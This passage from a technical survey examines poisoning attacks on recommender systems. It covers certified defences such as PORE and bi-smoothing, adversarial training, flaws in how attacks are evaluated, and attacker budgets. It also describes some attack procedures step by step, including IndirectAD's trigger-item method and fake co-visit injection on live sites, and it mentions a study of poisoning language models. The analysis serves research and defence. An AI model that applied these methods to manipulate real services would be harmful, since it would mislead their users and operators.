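Here p_r is the vote share of the r-th strongest protected item. To leave fewer than r protected items on the list, the attacker needs N − r + 1 other items to reach that share. P_c is the combined share of the c weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest other items, and σ is the number of contaminated subsets containing the user. All of these are divided by the total number of clean subsets.

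Because of the division by c, the attacker must spread votes over several rivals. Jia and colleagues compared PORE with an older certificate for classifiers, which treats each item separately, so one rival can receive all the contaminated votes. On MovieLens-10M, that certificate gave no guarantee against even one fake user.

### Confidence bounds on the votes

An operator can't train on every possible subset, so PORE samples some, usually 100,000. The number of times an item is recommended then follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion, gives a lower bound on each protected item's true share and an upper bound on every other item's share. Computing r from these conservative bounds keeps sampling error from inflating it.

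The bounds must hold for all users and items together, so each one has to be conservative. On MovieLens-100K, an item recommended in 5,000 of 100,000 subsets counts as having a share of about 4.6% instead of 5%. If it were recommended in 50 of 1,000 subsets, it would count as having only about 1.8%. The probability that r is wrong for any user is at most 0.1%. The certificate applies to a vote over all possible subsets, so a system that votes over a sample may resolve near-ties differently.

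The calculation also requires data without fake users. If the operator's records already contain some, the certificate covers only the effect of adding more.

### Accuracy, cost and reach

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three MovieLens datasets. As the base recommender, they used either an item-based one, which recommends items similar to those a user has rated, or BPR, the factorization model trained on pairs. They held out a quarter of each user's ratings and measured how many of ten recommended items were in the held-out set.

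Without an attack, PORE's vote reduced accuracy little or not at all. On MovieLens-100K, precision rose from 33.1% to 33.3% for the item-based recommender and from 35.0% to 35.2% for BPR. On MovieLens-1M, it fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for the item-based recommender but rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for BPR.

These results come from subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, while the main certificates used subsets of 200 and 500. The difference matters because the condition above implies that r is less than about N + 1 times the share of clean subsets. For ten-item lists, no item can be certified once that share falls below about 9%. This limits the number of fake users as follows:

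| Dataset | Users per subset | Most fake users with any item certified |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 200 | 10 (1.1%) |
| MovieLens-100K | 300 | 6 (0.6%) |
| MovieLens-1M | 500 | 27 (0.4%) |
| MovieLens-1M | 1,000 | 13 (0.2%) |

The certificate reaches even these limits only when nearly all of a user's clean votes go to one item. Many of the attacks described earlier used 1% fake users, or about 60 on MovieLens-1M, which is more than the certificate can cover at either subset size.

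Training time grows in proportion to both the size and the number of subsets. With 100,000 subsets of 200 users, PORE processes about 21,000 times as many user histories as one pass through MovieLens-100K. The base recommenders can train in parallel, and far fewer are enough for accurate recommendations, but using fewer weakens the certificate. For MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues used only 1,000 subsets to limit computation.

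### Deleting ratings as well as users

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, get a stronger certificate by limiting how many items each fake user may rate. Their method deletes each user with probability p_n and each remaining rating with probability p_e. A fake user with τ ratings has no effect if the method deletes either the account or all of its ratings. For e fake users, the probability that none has any effect is

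$$\big(p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\tau}\big)^{e}$$

For example, if there are ten fake users, deleting 90% of users removes all ten from 35% of samples. If the method also deletes 80% of the remaining ratings and each fake user has ten ratings, the share of samples with no fake ratings rises to 39%. But each base recommender then trains on about 2% of the ratings instead of 10%.

Lai and colleagues compared the two methods on MovieLens-100K with an item-based recommender and ten-item lists. Certified precision is the guaranteed share of recommendations that are among a user's held-out items, and certified recall is the guaranteed share of held-out items that the list includes. In percent, the results were:

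| Fake users | Precision, PORE | Precision, bi-smoothing | Recall, PORE | Recall, bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Three fake users reduce PORE's guarantee from two correct recommendations per list to about 0.5. Bi-smoothing does better, but its figures assume at most ten ratings per fake user, while PORE's allow any number. The fake users of Huang and colleagues had 30 filler items each, so the bi-smoothing certificate with a ten-rating limit wouldn't cover them.

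### Can the target still enter the list?

A promotion attack succeeds if the target item takes just one place in a user's list. Even if PORE guaranteed nine of ten items for every user, the target could take the remaining place on every list, for a hit ratio of 100%. The certificate rules this out only when r = N.

That is almost impossible with the published settings. On MovieLens-100K, one fake user appears in 21% of subsets of 200, so r can't exceed 8. On MovieLens-1M with subsets of 500, r can't exceed 9 once there are two fake users. PORE therefore limits how much an attacker can damage a list, but it gives almost no guarantee against promotion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to future work a bound on how many genuine users could see the target.

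The same votes could in principle certify that a particular target item stays off a list. The tenth item's clean votes would have to exceed the target's clean votes plus all the contaminated ones. On MovieLens-100K, for every 100 clean subsets containing a given user, one fake user contaminates 27 others, while the tenth item can have at most 10 clean votes. The certificate could work against even one fake user only if each subset contained at most 86 users.

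### Why the bounds are pessimistic

A recommender may withstand an attack even without a certificate against it. PORE's proof has to hold for any algorithm, so it assumes that a single fake user among 200 dictates the base recommender's output. When Lai and colleagues tested their method on classifying nodes in a graph, one setting certified no predictions against ten or more injected nodes, but its accuracy stayed at about 81% under an actual attack with up to 50.

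*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap for language models. It describes its certificates as conservative and tests a vote among 20 models against an attack that altered 10% of the training data. For one small model at a low sampling temperature, the vote cut the attack's success rate from 9–36%, depending on the topic, to below 2%.

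Using knowledge of the base algorithm could tighten the bounds. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for classifiers by combining certificates for the individual models with a vote among them.

PORE's guarantee is also pessimistic because it computes the worst attack separately for each user, although a real attacker has to use the same fake accounts against everyone. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) addresses this problem for node classification by bounding how many predictions one shared set of injected nodes can change. Its method certified a much larger share of nodes than earlier methods. A version for recommenders might bound how many users are recommended a target item, which is what a defence against promotion needs.

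### Adversarial training

Adversarial training instead tries to make a single recommender less sensitive to changes in its embeddings. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, describe the usual training loss as

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,L(\theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\delta)$$

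where θ contains the embeddings. At each step, the system finds the small shift Δ that harms its recommendations most, then trains to do well both with and without that shift. For the user at (−0.5, 0.6) in the first example, moving an item's embedding by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers its score by about 0.08. A favourite that leads another item by only 0.05 could lose its place, so training tries to widen the lead. SharpAP uses the same kind of worst-case shift from the attacker's side.

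The method needs no examples of fake users. However, *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) argues that an influential 2018 version was designed for evasion and works less well against poisoning. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that using the same size of shift for everyone can harm recommendations for users an attack wouldn't affect and give vulnerable users too little protection.

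Zhang and colleagues adjust the size of the shift to each user's embedding. They report that their method, PamaCF, improved average recommendation performance by 13.84% over the undefended model and reduced average attack success by 44.92% compared with the best other defence. Both figures are relative changes, averaged over the attacks they tested.

They also prove that adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training after the same number of epochs, with or without fake users. The proof covers a simplified recommender with one item, which users either like or dislike. It doesn't bound how far fake users can change a recommendation list.

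Part of the proven advantage may also come from faster learning. When ε is close to zero, the adversarial loss is almost exactly 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, so each training step is larger even though the embeddings are hardly disturbed. The theorem allows such small disturbances, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from them and how much from the larger steps.

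## How attacks are measured and compared

Certificates cover only small numbers of fake users, so most of what is known about these attacks comes from experiments. Nearly all of them follow the same steps:

1. Clean a public dataset and hold back some interactions for measuring recommendation quality.
2. Choose the target items.
3. Generate the fake users within the profile budget.
4. Train the victim with and without them.
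5. Compare the target's hit ratio and the quality of the other recommendations.

Every step involves choices that can change the result, and papers often make them differently.

### Choices that change the result

Cleaning a dataset usually removes users with few interactions, whose recommendations may be the easiest to change. It also reduces the number of fake accounts that a percentage budget allows. The full Yelp dataset listed in *Towards Robust Recommendation* has almost 2 million users, with an average of 3.5 ratings each. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) kept only users and items with at least ten interactions, which left 54,632 users with an average of 24 each. Fang and colleagues used Yelp data with 11,534 users. A 1% budget therefore means about 19,900, 546 and 115 fake accounts respectively.

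Experimenters also choose how to convert star ratings to yes-or-no data. They can count every rating as a yes, as Huang and colleagues did, or only ratings above a threshold. RecAD's version of MovieLens-1M is missing only 90 users and 4 items, but it is missing 43% of the ratings. The ten-interaction rule can explain fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 430,000 missing ratings, so a threshold probably removed the rest.

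The choice of targets matters because an unpopular item has more room to rise, while a popular one can also lose places it already holds in recommendation lists. The way hits are counted also varies between papers. If five targets each reach a random 2% of users, the usual hit ratio is 2%, but the share of users who see at least one target is almost 10%.

The baseline attacks also need to be tuned as carefully as the new one. Li, Di and Chen tuned their own attack but left the others at their default settings, and that difference alone can make an attack appear stronger. One such setting is the number of filler items, whose best value differs between attacks and datasets.

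Experimenters usually retrain the victim model from scratch, but a live service may only update its existing model, which can make an attack weaker or stronger. In the one-factor example, retraining with one fake rating of 5 moves the target's factor from 1.5 to 2.2. A single gradient step from the existing model, with a step size of 0.05, moves it only to 1.85. If the operator fits the factor to the new rating alone, it moves to 5/(1 + 1) = 2.5.

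Results vary with the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and often the data split. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reports the average, lowest and highest demotion results over ten data splits and attacks. Many studies of promotion attacks report only an average.

Variation between target items can be even larger. In the main test by Huang and colleagues on MovieLens-100K, the best attack averaged 1.51% across ten target items, with a standard deviation of 1.22 points. The standard error of that average is 1.22/√10, or about 0.39 points. The next best attack averaged 0.90%, which is only about 1.6 standard errors lower. If both attacks promoted the same ten items, comparing them item by item would give stronger evidence than comparing their averages.

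### Which settings dominate

*Towards Robust Recommendation* calls MovieLens one of the most widely used datasets for recommender systems. It is also unusually dense, with users averaging 106 ratings in MovieLens-100K and 166 in MovieLens-1M, compared with about 4 in a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2014. Findings from MovieLens may therefore apply poorly to shops where most customers leave few ratings.

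The hit ratio is the most common measure. The same survey lists 17 entries for optimized, generative and reinforcement-learning attacks, and 14 of them use it. The survey's own tests on star ratings instead measure the average prediction error, which is a poor measure of promotion because an average over many items can stay almost the same while one item rises a long way. AUSH raised this error on MovieLens-100K only from 0.754 to 0.762 stars with fake users equal to 20% of genuine ones.

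### Multiples and absolute effects

A large multiple can describe a small effect when almost no users saw the target before the attack. For example, the 52.6-fold increase that Huang and colleagues report on Last.fm means that about 11 of 701 users saw the target. The starting value of 0.03% corresponds to about two hits across ten targets. With one hit instead of two, the multiple would have been about twice as large for the same attack.

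Two results can't be compared as a multiple when the starting value is zero, but the difference in percentage points is still meaningful. With 0.1% poisoned data on Amazon Books, *IndirectAD* reports a hit ratio of 1.14% on twenty-item lists and zero for the closest baseline, a difference of 1.14 percentage points.

Relative measures of defences have the same weakness. One measure described in *Towards Robust Recommendation* is

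$$RI=1-\frac{HR_{\text{defence}}-HR_{\text{clean}}}{HR_{\text{attack}}-HR_{\text{clean}}}$$

A defence's score is the share of the attack's increase in hit ratio that the defence removes. It equals 1 if the defence restores the original hit ratio and 0 if it has no effect. One detector cut the poison model's hit ratio from 1.51% to 0.67%, compared with 0.25% before the attack, so its score is 0.84/1.26, or 0.67. But if an attack raises the hit ratio by only 0.01 percentage points, a chance difference of that size can move the score from 0 to 1.

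A paper should report the hit ratio before and after the attack, the number of genuine users over which it was measured, and the number of fake accounts. It should also give the result of the best heuristic attack with the same budget, how much results vary across targets and across training runs, and the accuracy of the other recommendations. The hit ratio of a randomly filled list is also useful, because some attacks stay below it.

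Dividing the number of people gained by the number of fake accounts used shows how attacks differ in scale. Fang and colleagues gained about 45 people per fake account on Yelp with a 0.5% budget, while Huang and colleagues gained about one person for every four fake accounts on MovieLens-100K with a 5% budget. This ratio doesn't rank the two attacks because their datasets, victims and budgets all differ.

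### Three toolkits

Wang, Ye and colleagues built RecAD because papers processed data differently, used different attack settings and often published no code. Two other toolkits have similar aims. *ARLib*, by Ma, Wang and Li, offers the widest choice of attacks, and *Towards Robust Recommendation* introduces ShillingREC.

| Toolkit | Attacks | Victims | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecAD (2023) | Eight compared: random, average, bandwagon, segment, WGAN, unrolled training, AUSH, LegUP | Several, including LightGCN | Six detectors |
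| ARLib | Fourteen, including random, bandwagon, AUSH, gradient ascent, the poison model, RAPU, PoisonRec, CLeaR and three federated attacks | Ten: three factorization or neural models, two graph networks and five contrastive models | None listed |
| ShillingREC (2024) | Six compared: random, average, bandwagon, love/hate, AUSH, unrolled training | Factorization, NeuMF, LightGCN, SGL | None compared |

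WGAN is a variant of the generative adversarial network. LegUP is a later attack from the group that developed AUSH. The love/hate attack gives the target item the highest rating and randomly chosen filler items the lowest.

ARLib's list of attacks omits the average and segment attacks and the unrolled attack by Tang and colleagues, so it lacks some of the most useful comparisons. When an attack was designed for star ratings, ARLib converts the ratings to clicks. *Towards Robust Recommendation* argues that this can be unfair to such attacks, because the fake profiles lose any information carried by their ratings.

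Nobody appears to have released a comparable toolkit in 2025 or 2026, or published a dedicated reproducibility study of these attacks. The closest substitutes for such a study are the toolkits' own comparisons and the reruns of existing attacks in papers that propose a rival one.

### What the comparisons found

RecAD's comparison gives these values of HR@10, in percent:

| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
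|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Bandwagon | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Segment | 0.69 | 0.57 | 3.97 |
| WGAN | 0.23 | 1.43 | 16.46 |
| Unrolled training | 0.78 | 1.87 | 4.41 |
| AUSH | 0.71 | 1.35 | 5.83 |
| LegUP | 0.94 | 0.68 | 18.47 |

On MovieLens-1M, the segment attack reached about 41 of the 5,950 users, almost as many as AUSH (about 42) and the unrolled attack (about 46), compared with 30 without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't state the victim model, the number of fake users or the number of runs for this comparison, so such small gaps could be due to chance.

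Optimization had a clearer advantage on Yelp, where all four heuristics left the target with fewer recommendations than before the attack. In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang and colleagues also found that heuristic attacks can reduce a target's exposure. A likely reason is that fake users also promote their filler items, which then compete with the target. LegUP also lowered the target's hit ratio on Yelp, although it ranked first on the other two datasets.

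The RecAD paper describes AUSH and the unrolled attack as the best on every dataset and measure, but its own figures contradict this. The comparison is also not entirely equal, because the unrolled attack, AUSH and LegUP saw only 20% of the data, while the heuristics and WGAN had white-box access. This should favour the heuristics, though their simple rules use little of the extra information.

ShillingREC's comparison on click data used far more fake users, 20% of the number of genuine ones. Across twelve combinations of victim and dataset, a heuristic had the highest HR@10 in three, and the unrolled attack did worse than the random attack in four. *Towards Robust Recommendation* nevertheless concludes that learned attacks are more effective than heuristics. That holds for most of the combinations, but the length of the recommendation list can reverse the order, as these hit ratios in percent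 show:

| Attack | LightGCN, MovieLens-100K, top 10 | Top 50 | NeuMF, CiaoDVD, top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Random | 0.45 | 1.4 | 0 | 98.9 |
| Bandwagon | 0.23 | 1.0 | 96.3 | 97.8 |
| AUSH | 0.34 | 51.0 | 0 | 98.9 |
| Unrolled training | 0.11 | 30.8 | 63.2 | 73.8 |

On CiaoDVD, a film-review dataset, the random attack failed completely on ten-item lists but reached almost every user on fifty-item lists. Its NDCG score implies that the target typically ranked around 42nd. A paper that reported only one list length could make the attack look either useless or nearly perfect.

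These results also rest on very few target items. ShillingREC sets the number of targets at 0.5% of the number of fake users, which gives about one item on MovieLens-100K. The hit ratios for CiaoDVD are all consistent with a test on 462 of the full dataset's 17,615 users.

The toolkit evidence also gives only mixed support to the finding that contrastive recommenders are easier to poison. *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes SGL, one of these recommenders, as more robust than the other victims. SGL had a lower HR@10 than LightGCN in nine of twelve comparisons. But under the unrolled attack, its HR@10 was higher on both MovieLens datasets (6.4% against 0.1% on the smaller one), so SGL's apparent robustness may depend on the attack.

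### Testing stealth

The most direct test of stealth is to run a detector, delete the accounts it flags, retrain the victim and measure the hit ratio again. Many papers instead report the detector's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and its recall, the share of fake accounts that it flags. Wang, Ye and colleagues recommend both tests because the results can conflict. In their experiments on MovieLens-1M, the target items of the average attack and WGAN ranked higher after the accounts flagged by a detector were removed.

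The same experiments show why deletion tests need repeated runs. LegUP had the highest HR@10 before detection and the lowest afterwards. Yet the detector, PCASelectUser, found only 5.7% of LegUP's fake users in RecAD's detection tests. Removing so few accounts is unlikely to explain the whole drop, so some of it may come from chance variation between training runs.

A detector that has never seen an attack is a weak test of that attack's stealth, because the attack may go unnoticed only until the operator retrains the detector on examples of it. For instance, a detector trained only on the bandwagon attack may learn to look for a few bestsellers among random items and miss any attack that chooses fillers differently. Huang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used a harder test by training detectors on examples of each attack. But an operator won't have labelled examples when an attack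 begins, so a paper should report results from both tests.

Detectors that need no labels avoid this dependence. One such detector in RecAD, FAP, caught 97% of the segment attack's fake users, 33% of LegUP's and 18% of the unrolled attack's. This suggests that learned profiles are harder to detect without labeled examples. These figures may be unreliable, though, because the combined score reported for FAP against the random attack is impossible given its precision and recall.

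RecAD's three supervised detectors performed almost equally well against every attack. The best, BayesDetector, caught about 90% of fake users each time. However, the published precision and recall imply that about 39% of the accounts in these tests were fake, compared with about 5% in the tests of PCASelectUser and FAP.

The share of accounts that are fake strongly affects a detector's precision. BayesDetector wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine users. With one fake account per hundred genuine ones, it would flag about six genuine users for every fake one it caught, and its precision would fall from about 91% to about 14%.

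Nearly all these tests use simulated fraud. *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that researchers lack data on real fraudulent users. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Attacks and detections in recommender systems*, find that defences rarely address the unlabelled data of a working service. To make the simulated evidence more useful, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, link over 30 attacks to over 40 countermeasures and record which attacks each countermeasure is expected to stop or miss.

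## What attackers can know and how many accounts they can run

Experimenters choose what data the attacker holds and how many accounts the attacker controls, both of which an attacker on a real service has to obtain. The table compares these assumptions for most of the attacks described so far. "Data" means genuine users' interactions with the victim's service, "queries" are recommendations the attacker collects from it, and a dash marks a missing figure.

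| Attack | Data known | Model known | Queries | Fake users | Actions per fake user | Genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | Yes | None | Up to 15% or more | – | 138,000 |
| List-based loss | All | Yes | None | 0.3–5% | 21 | 8,844 and 11,534 |
| Random walk | All | Yes | None | 1–5% | 11 | 943 and 5,073 |
| Poison model | All, or 30% | Yes | None | 0.5–5% | 31 | 701 to 6,040 |
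| CLeaR | All | Yes | None | 1% | – | Up to 75,887 |
| Unrolled training | All or part | No | None | 1% | – | 13,100 |
| LOKI | All | No | None | 3% | 15 | 22,363 |
| AUSH | All | No | None | 50 accounts (5%) | 94 | 943 |
| SharpAP | All | No | None | 1% | – | 6,040 to 52,643 |
| RAGAN | All or half | No | None | 0.5–3% | – | About 1,400 |
| IndirectAD | Half | No | None | 0.05–0.1% | – | 6,040 to 31,971 |
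| PUDA | 20% | No | A limited number | 2% | – | About 40,000 |
| DDSP | 10% | No | None | 1% | – | About 35,600 |
| FedRecAttack | 1% | Item embeddings | None | 3–5% | Up to 60 items per round | 943 to 6,040 |
| PoisonFRS | None | Item embeddings | None | 0.03% | 60 items per round | 3,753 (Steam) |
| Model extraction | None | No | 5,000 histories | 1% | – | 6,040 |
| Reverse Attack | None | No | 100,000 lists | 1–5% | Up to 50 | 6,040 |
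| AlignPoison | None | No | 100 or more | 0.5–1% of histories | 3 or 4 | 36,619 training examples |

Attackers who don't know the model mostly need data or queries instead. Attackers in the federated setting need little or no data because the server sends them the item embeddings. AlignPoison needs few queries but promotes the target only after its trigger appears. The largest recommender attacked in the table had 138,000 users, so none of these experiments tested an attack on a system the size of a major platform.

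### Public ratings and private clicks

The argument that attackers can obtain user data is based on public records, such as the ratings on Amazon and Yelp and the likes and follows that FedRecAttack uses. *IndirectAD* also cites released datasets, such as the anonymized film ratings from the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve Netflix's recommendations.

These records cover only part of what a recommender can learn from. A shop can train on every page view and purchase, and a video service on how long people watch, but outsiders normally can't see this data. If buyers review 2% of their purchases, a crawler that collects every review still misses the other 98% and all the page views.

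Experiments with partial data don't fully reproduce this gap. The poison model lost little of its effect when the attacker saw only 30% of the ratings, but those ratings were the same kind of data as the hidden ones. On a real service, people who write reviews may differ from people who only click, so a crawled sample could lead the attacker to choose the wrong filler items. *IndirectAD* fits the fake users to half of the genuine users and then tests them on a model trained on everyone. The test is meant to imitate an attacker with outdated data, but both halves come from the same dataset, so it is weak evidence about changes over several years. *IndirectAD* also acknowledges that data from an unrelated platform may transfer less well.

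Yang and colleagues, who designed RAGAN, compared the data that 14 attacks require. By their count, ten need all of the victim's training data, three need only part of it, and one needs only public recommendation lists. They consider full access unrealistic because services may restrict or deliberately alter the data they publish and limit how much anyone can download. Their count is somewhat too strict, since it places the poison model among the ten even though it was tested with 30% of the ratings.

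They also argue that attackers can rarely know the victim model, because real services may combine several models and update them often. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and their experiments use only one victim model at a time. Combining models could weaken an attack considerably. Suppose a service averages the scores of three models, and the fake users raise the target's score by 0.6 in the model they were fitted to and by 0.1 in each of the other two. The average then rises by only about 0.27. An attacker could respond by fitting the fake users to several surrogate models, as LOKI's simulator does.

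Retraining can hinder or help an attacker. If a service trains only on the last 30 days of activity, fake accounts have to keep interacting with items to stay in the data. But frequent retraining gives the attacker faster feedback. The 1,000 retrainings in the earlier PoisonRec example would take six weeks if the service retrained hourly, compared with almost three years if it retrained nightly.

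### From percentages to accounts

With 302 fake accounts (5%) on MovieLens-1M, the attack by Huang and colleagues reached about 60 of the 6,040 genuine users (a hit ratio of 0.0099), up from about ten before the attack. The bandwagon attack reached about 48 users with the same number of accounts, so optimization added about 12.

Each fake user rated 31 items, including the target. The attacker therefore submitted about 9,400 ratings, or about 190 for every additional person who saw the target.

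On a platform with 100 million users, 1% is a million accounts and 5% is five million. At 31 ratings each, the five million would have to submit 155 million ratings. Even the smallest share in the table, 0.03%, is 30,000 accounts. If the 5% attack worked as well on this platform as on MovieLens-1M, it would gain the target about 820,000 people, or about one for every six fake accounts.

### Share or absolute number

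Whether an attacker really needs the same share on a larger platform depends on how the recommender treats empty cells. The one-factor item from the section on matrix factorization makes the difference clear. With a weight c for each cell, its value is

$$v=\frac{\sum c\,u\,r}{\lambda+\sum c\,u^2}$$

Take λ = 1, give every user u = 1, and suppose that no genuine user has interacted with the target.

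If the model fits only the ratings that exist, genuine users who haven't rated the target don't enter either sum. Ten fake users who each rate it 5 then give v = 50/11, or about 4.5, whether the service has a thousand users or a million. In this case the absolute number of fake accounts matters.

A model trained on clicks may instead count every empty cell as a zero with a low weight, say 0.01. On a service with 1,000 genuine users, ten fake clicks with weight 1 then give v = 10/(1 + 10 + 10), or 0.48. With a million genuine users, the same ten clicks give only 0.001, and the attacker needs about 9,100 accounts to reach 0.48. On both services, reaching 0.48 takes a number of fake accounts equal to roughly 1% of the genuine users.

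However, the relevant group can be much smaller than the whole platform. If only 1,000 of the million users have the taste that this factor measures, and the others have u = 0, the others drop out of both sums and ten accounts are enough again. The attacker can then reach at most those 1,000 people, but a seller of specialist products may not want to reach anyone else.

Earlier results are consistent with this. The list-based attack gained far more people per fake account on star ratings than the poison model did on yes-or-no data, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. In *Reverse Attack*, 100 fake accounts were enough to have a large effect in one Amazon music subcategory. For a new or obscure item, the number of fake accounts relative to the item's own audience is therefore probably more informative than their share of all users.

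The example leaves out competition between items. A large platform also has a large catalogue, so the last item on a user's list is likely to suit that user well, and the target needs a higher score to displace it.

### Promoting an easier item first

*IndirectAD*, from November 2025, answers the objection that nobody can control 1% of a large platform's users. Its attacker chooses a "trigger item" that the targeted users are easier to persuade to want, and links the target to it. Unlike AlignPoison's trigger, this item doesn't have to be in a user's history for the target to appear. The attack works as follows:

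1. Train a weighted matrix factorization surrogate on the available data.
2. For each candidate item, take one optimization step towards promoting it and measure how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger.
3. Fill the fake profiles with random items, and add both the trigger and the target to each one.
4. Retrain the surrogate and adjust the fake profiles along the gradient of the loss below, keeping the trigger and the target together. Repeat this step 50 times.

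$$L=\alpha L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$$

The two parts of the loss measure how far each item is from the targeted users' recommendation lists, and α is normally 0.5. For example, campers may have little interest in a particular mug but readily accept a lantern. If the fake users choose both, training moves the mug closer to the lantern and therefore to the campers.

The trigger is thus a filler item that all the fake users share and that the attacker also promotes. Sharing it may matter more than promoting it. When the designers varied α between 0.1 and 0.9, the hit ratio stayed between 0.95% and 1.04%. The attack worked as well at α = 0.9 as at α = 0.5, even though promoting the trigger has only a tenth of the weight at α = 0.9.

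The choice of trigger matters. On Amazon book data with 0.1% fake users, the trigger from step 2 gave a hit ratio of 1.14%, compared with 0.53% for a simpler rule that picks the item that ranks highest among the targeted users compared with everyone else. Testing all 20,679 books as triggers took over three hours, but testing only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept about 95% of the effect.

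### How small the budget and the effect are

The lowest budget, 0.05%, amounted to one fake account on MovieLens-1M, four on Amazon art supplies, five on the book data and seven on Steam. These counts are based on the half of the users that the attacker could see. If the victim trained on all users, as the description implies, the fake accounts' true share was only about half as large.

With five accounts, the attack achieved a hit ratio of 0.38% on twenty-item lists of books for a cluster of users with similar tastes, while the unrolled attack by Tang and colleagues achieved zero. All the hit ratios in this test are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the cluster had about 1,050 people. If so, five accounts reached about four of them, and ten accounts reached about twelve.

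The effect was much weaker when the attacker targeted a random third of users instead of a cluster. With five accounts, the hit ratio against the factorization model was 0.0117%, equivalent to less than one person. Recommending each user twenty books at random from the 20,679 available would give almost 0.1%. The two results support the view that a small attack needs to target users with similar tastes.

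On MovieLens-1M, one account raised the hit ratio on the factorization model from 5.82% to 6.20%. But in the test with 0.1% fake users, the hit ratio before the attack was 5.36%. The 0.46-point difference between the two no-attack results is larger than the attack's 0.38-point gain, so the gain may be due to chance. The same is true of one of the other two victim models.

The comparison with the unrolled attack is also uncertain. In the main comparison for random users, the unrolled attack scored zero with both five and ten accounts. In a later test on the book data, also with random users and the factorization model, it reached 0.15% with five accounts and 0.31% with ten. The new attack reached 0.19% and 0.74%. The difference at five accounts is within the reported variation between runs, but the new attack has a clear lead at ten. The later test may have used different target items, but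 its results don't support the claim that earlier attacks fail completely at these budgets.

Some earlier attacks had also worked with less than 1%. The list-based attack on Yelp used 0.3%, although that attacker knew the victim model and all the ratings. On a platform with 100 million users, 0.05% is still 50,000 accounts, while the largest test of *IndirectAD* used 15. The paper acknowledges that a small budget doesn't remove the cost of registering accounts or the risk of detection.

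Pairing the same two items in every profile also leaves a pattern. A simple detector based on how often a profile's items occur together scored 0.72 at separating fake from genuine users, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.60 on the unrolled attack. Using the pair in only 30% of the profiles lowered the detector's score to 0.61 but cut the hit ratio from 0.74% to 0.40%.

An older detector scored at most 0.22, which the attack's designers present as a failure to detect the attack. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking and score at least 0.78.

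### Fake visits on real services

Yang and colleagues state that researchers have attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp in experiments, and that Amazon, Sony and eBay have reported suffering such attacks. They don't say how many accounts were used in these cases. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang and Gong, 2017) gives more detailed evidence from tests of an attack on live pages of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

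They targeted lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which depend on how often visitors open two items in the same session. A service of this kind calculates the similarity of items i and j as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i,w_j)}$$

where w_ij counts these shared visits, or co-visits, and w_i and w_j count all visits to each item. YouTube's published version multiplies w_i by w_j to get the denominator. The platform's total number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so a page with few visitors is about as easy to influence on a huge site as on a small one. The attack adds fake co-visits, and an optimization decides how many to spend on each page.

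Yang and Gong used one computer to promote 20 YouTube videos over three weeks. On average, each appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views between them. Those were past views, so the total doesn't show how many people saw the promoted video. They chose only videos with 500 to 10,000 views, because more popular ones needed more fake visits than their equipment could produce.

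The effects were smaller elsewhere. A target restaurant on Yelp appeared beside more than 20 others, and a target person on LinkedIn gained about 15 places on other people's pages. The LinkedIn test used five accounts and the eBay test used ten. Most fake-user experiments use far more, but each account in these tests made many visits.

The attack worked better when the attacker knew more. More than half of the attempts on YouTube succeeded, but a smaller share succeeded on eBay, where Yang and Gong had to estimate each item's view count. In a simulation, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%. Hiding public numbers can therefore be a defence, although it removes information that some users want.

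The study also tested personalized recommendations on YouTube, using 25 accounts the researchers had registered as victims instead of real users' accounts. The target video appeared in more of these accounts' recommendation lists as the number of fake co-visits rose.

These experiments show that outsiders could steer recommendations on working services without knowing the algorithm. They don't test fake profiles fitted to a model with learned embeddings. Amazon replaced its view-based lists with purchase-based ones once an item sold more than a few copies, and the researchers didn't test fake purchases because they considered them too expensive. The researchers reported the attacks to the companies, whose systems may have changed considerably since 2017.

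### What a large set of accounts costs

A US criminal case over royalty fraud gives an idea of how many accounts one determined person can run. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned, most of them generated by AI, and collected the royalties. The scheme was not an attack on a recommender and didn't depend on one showing the songs to anyone, since he was paid for plays by his own accounts.

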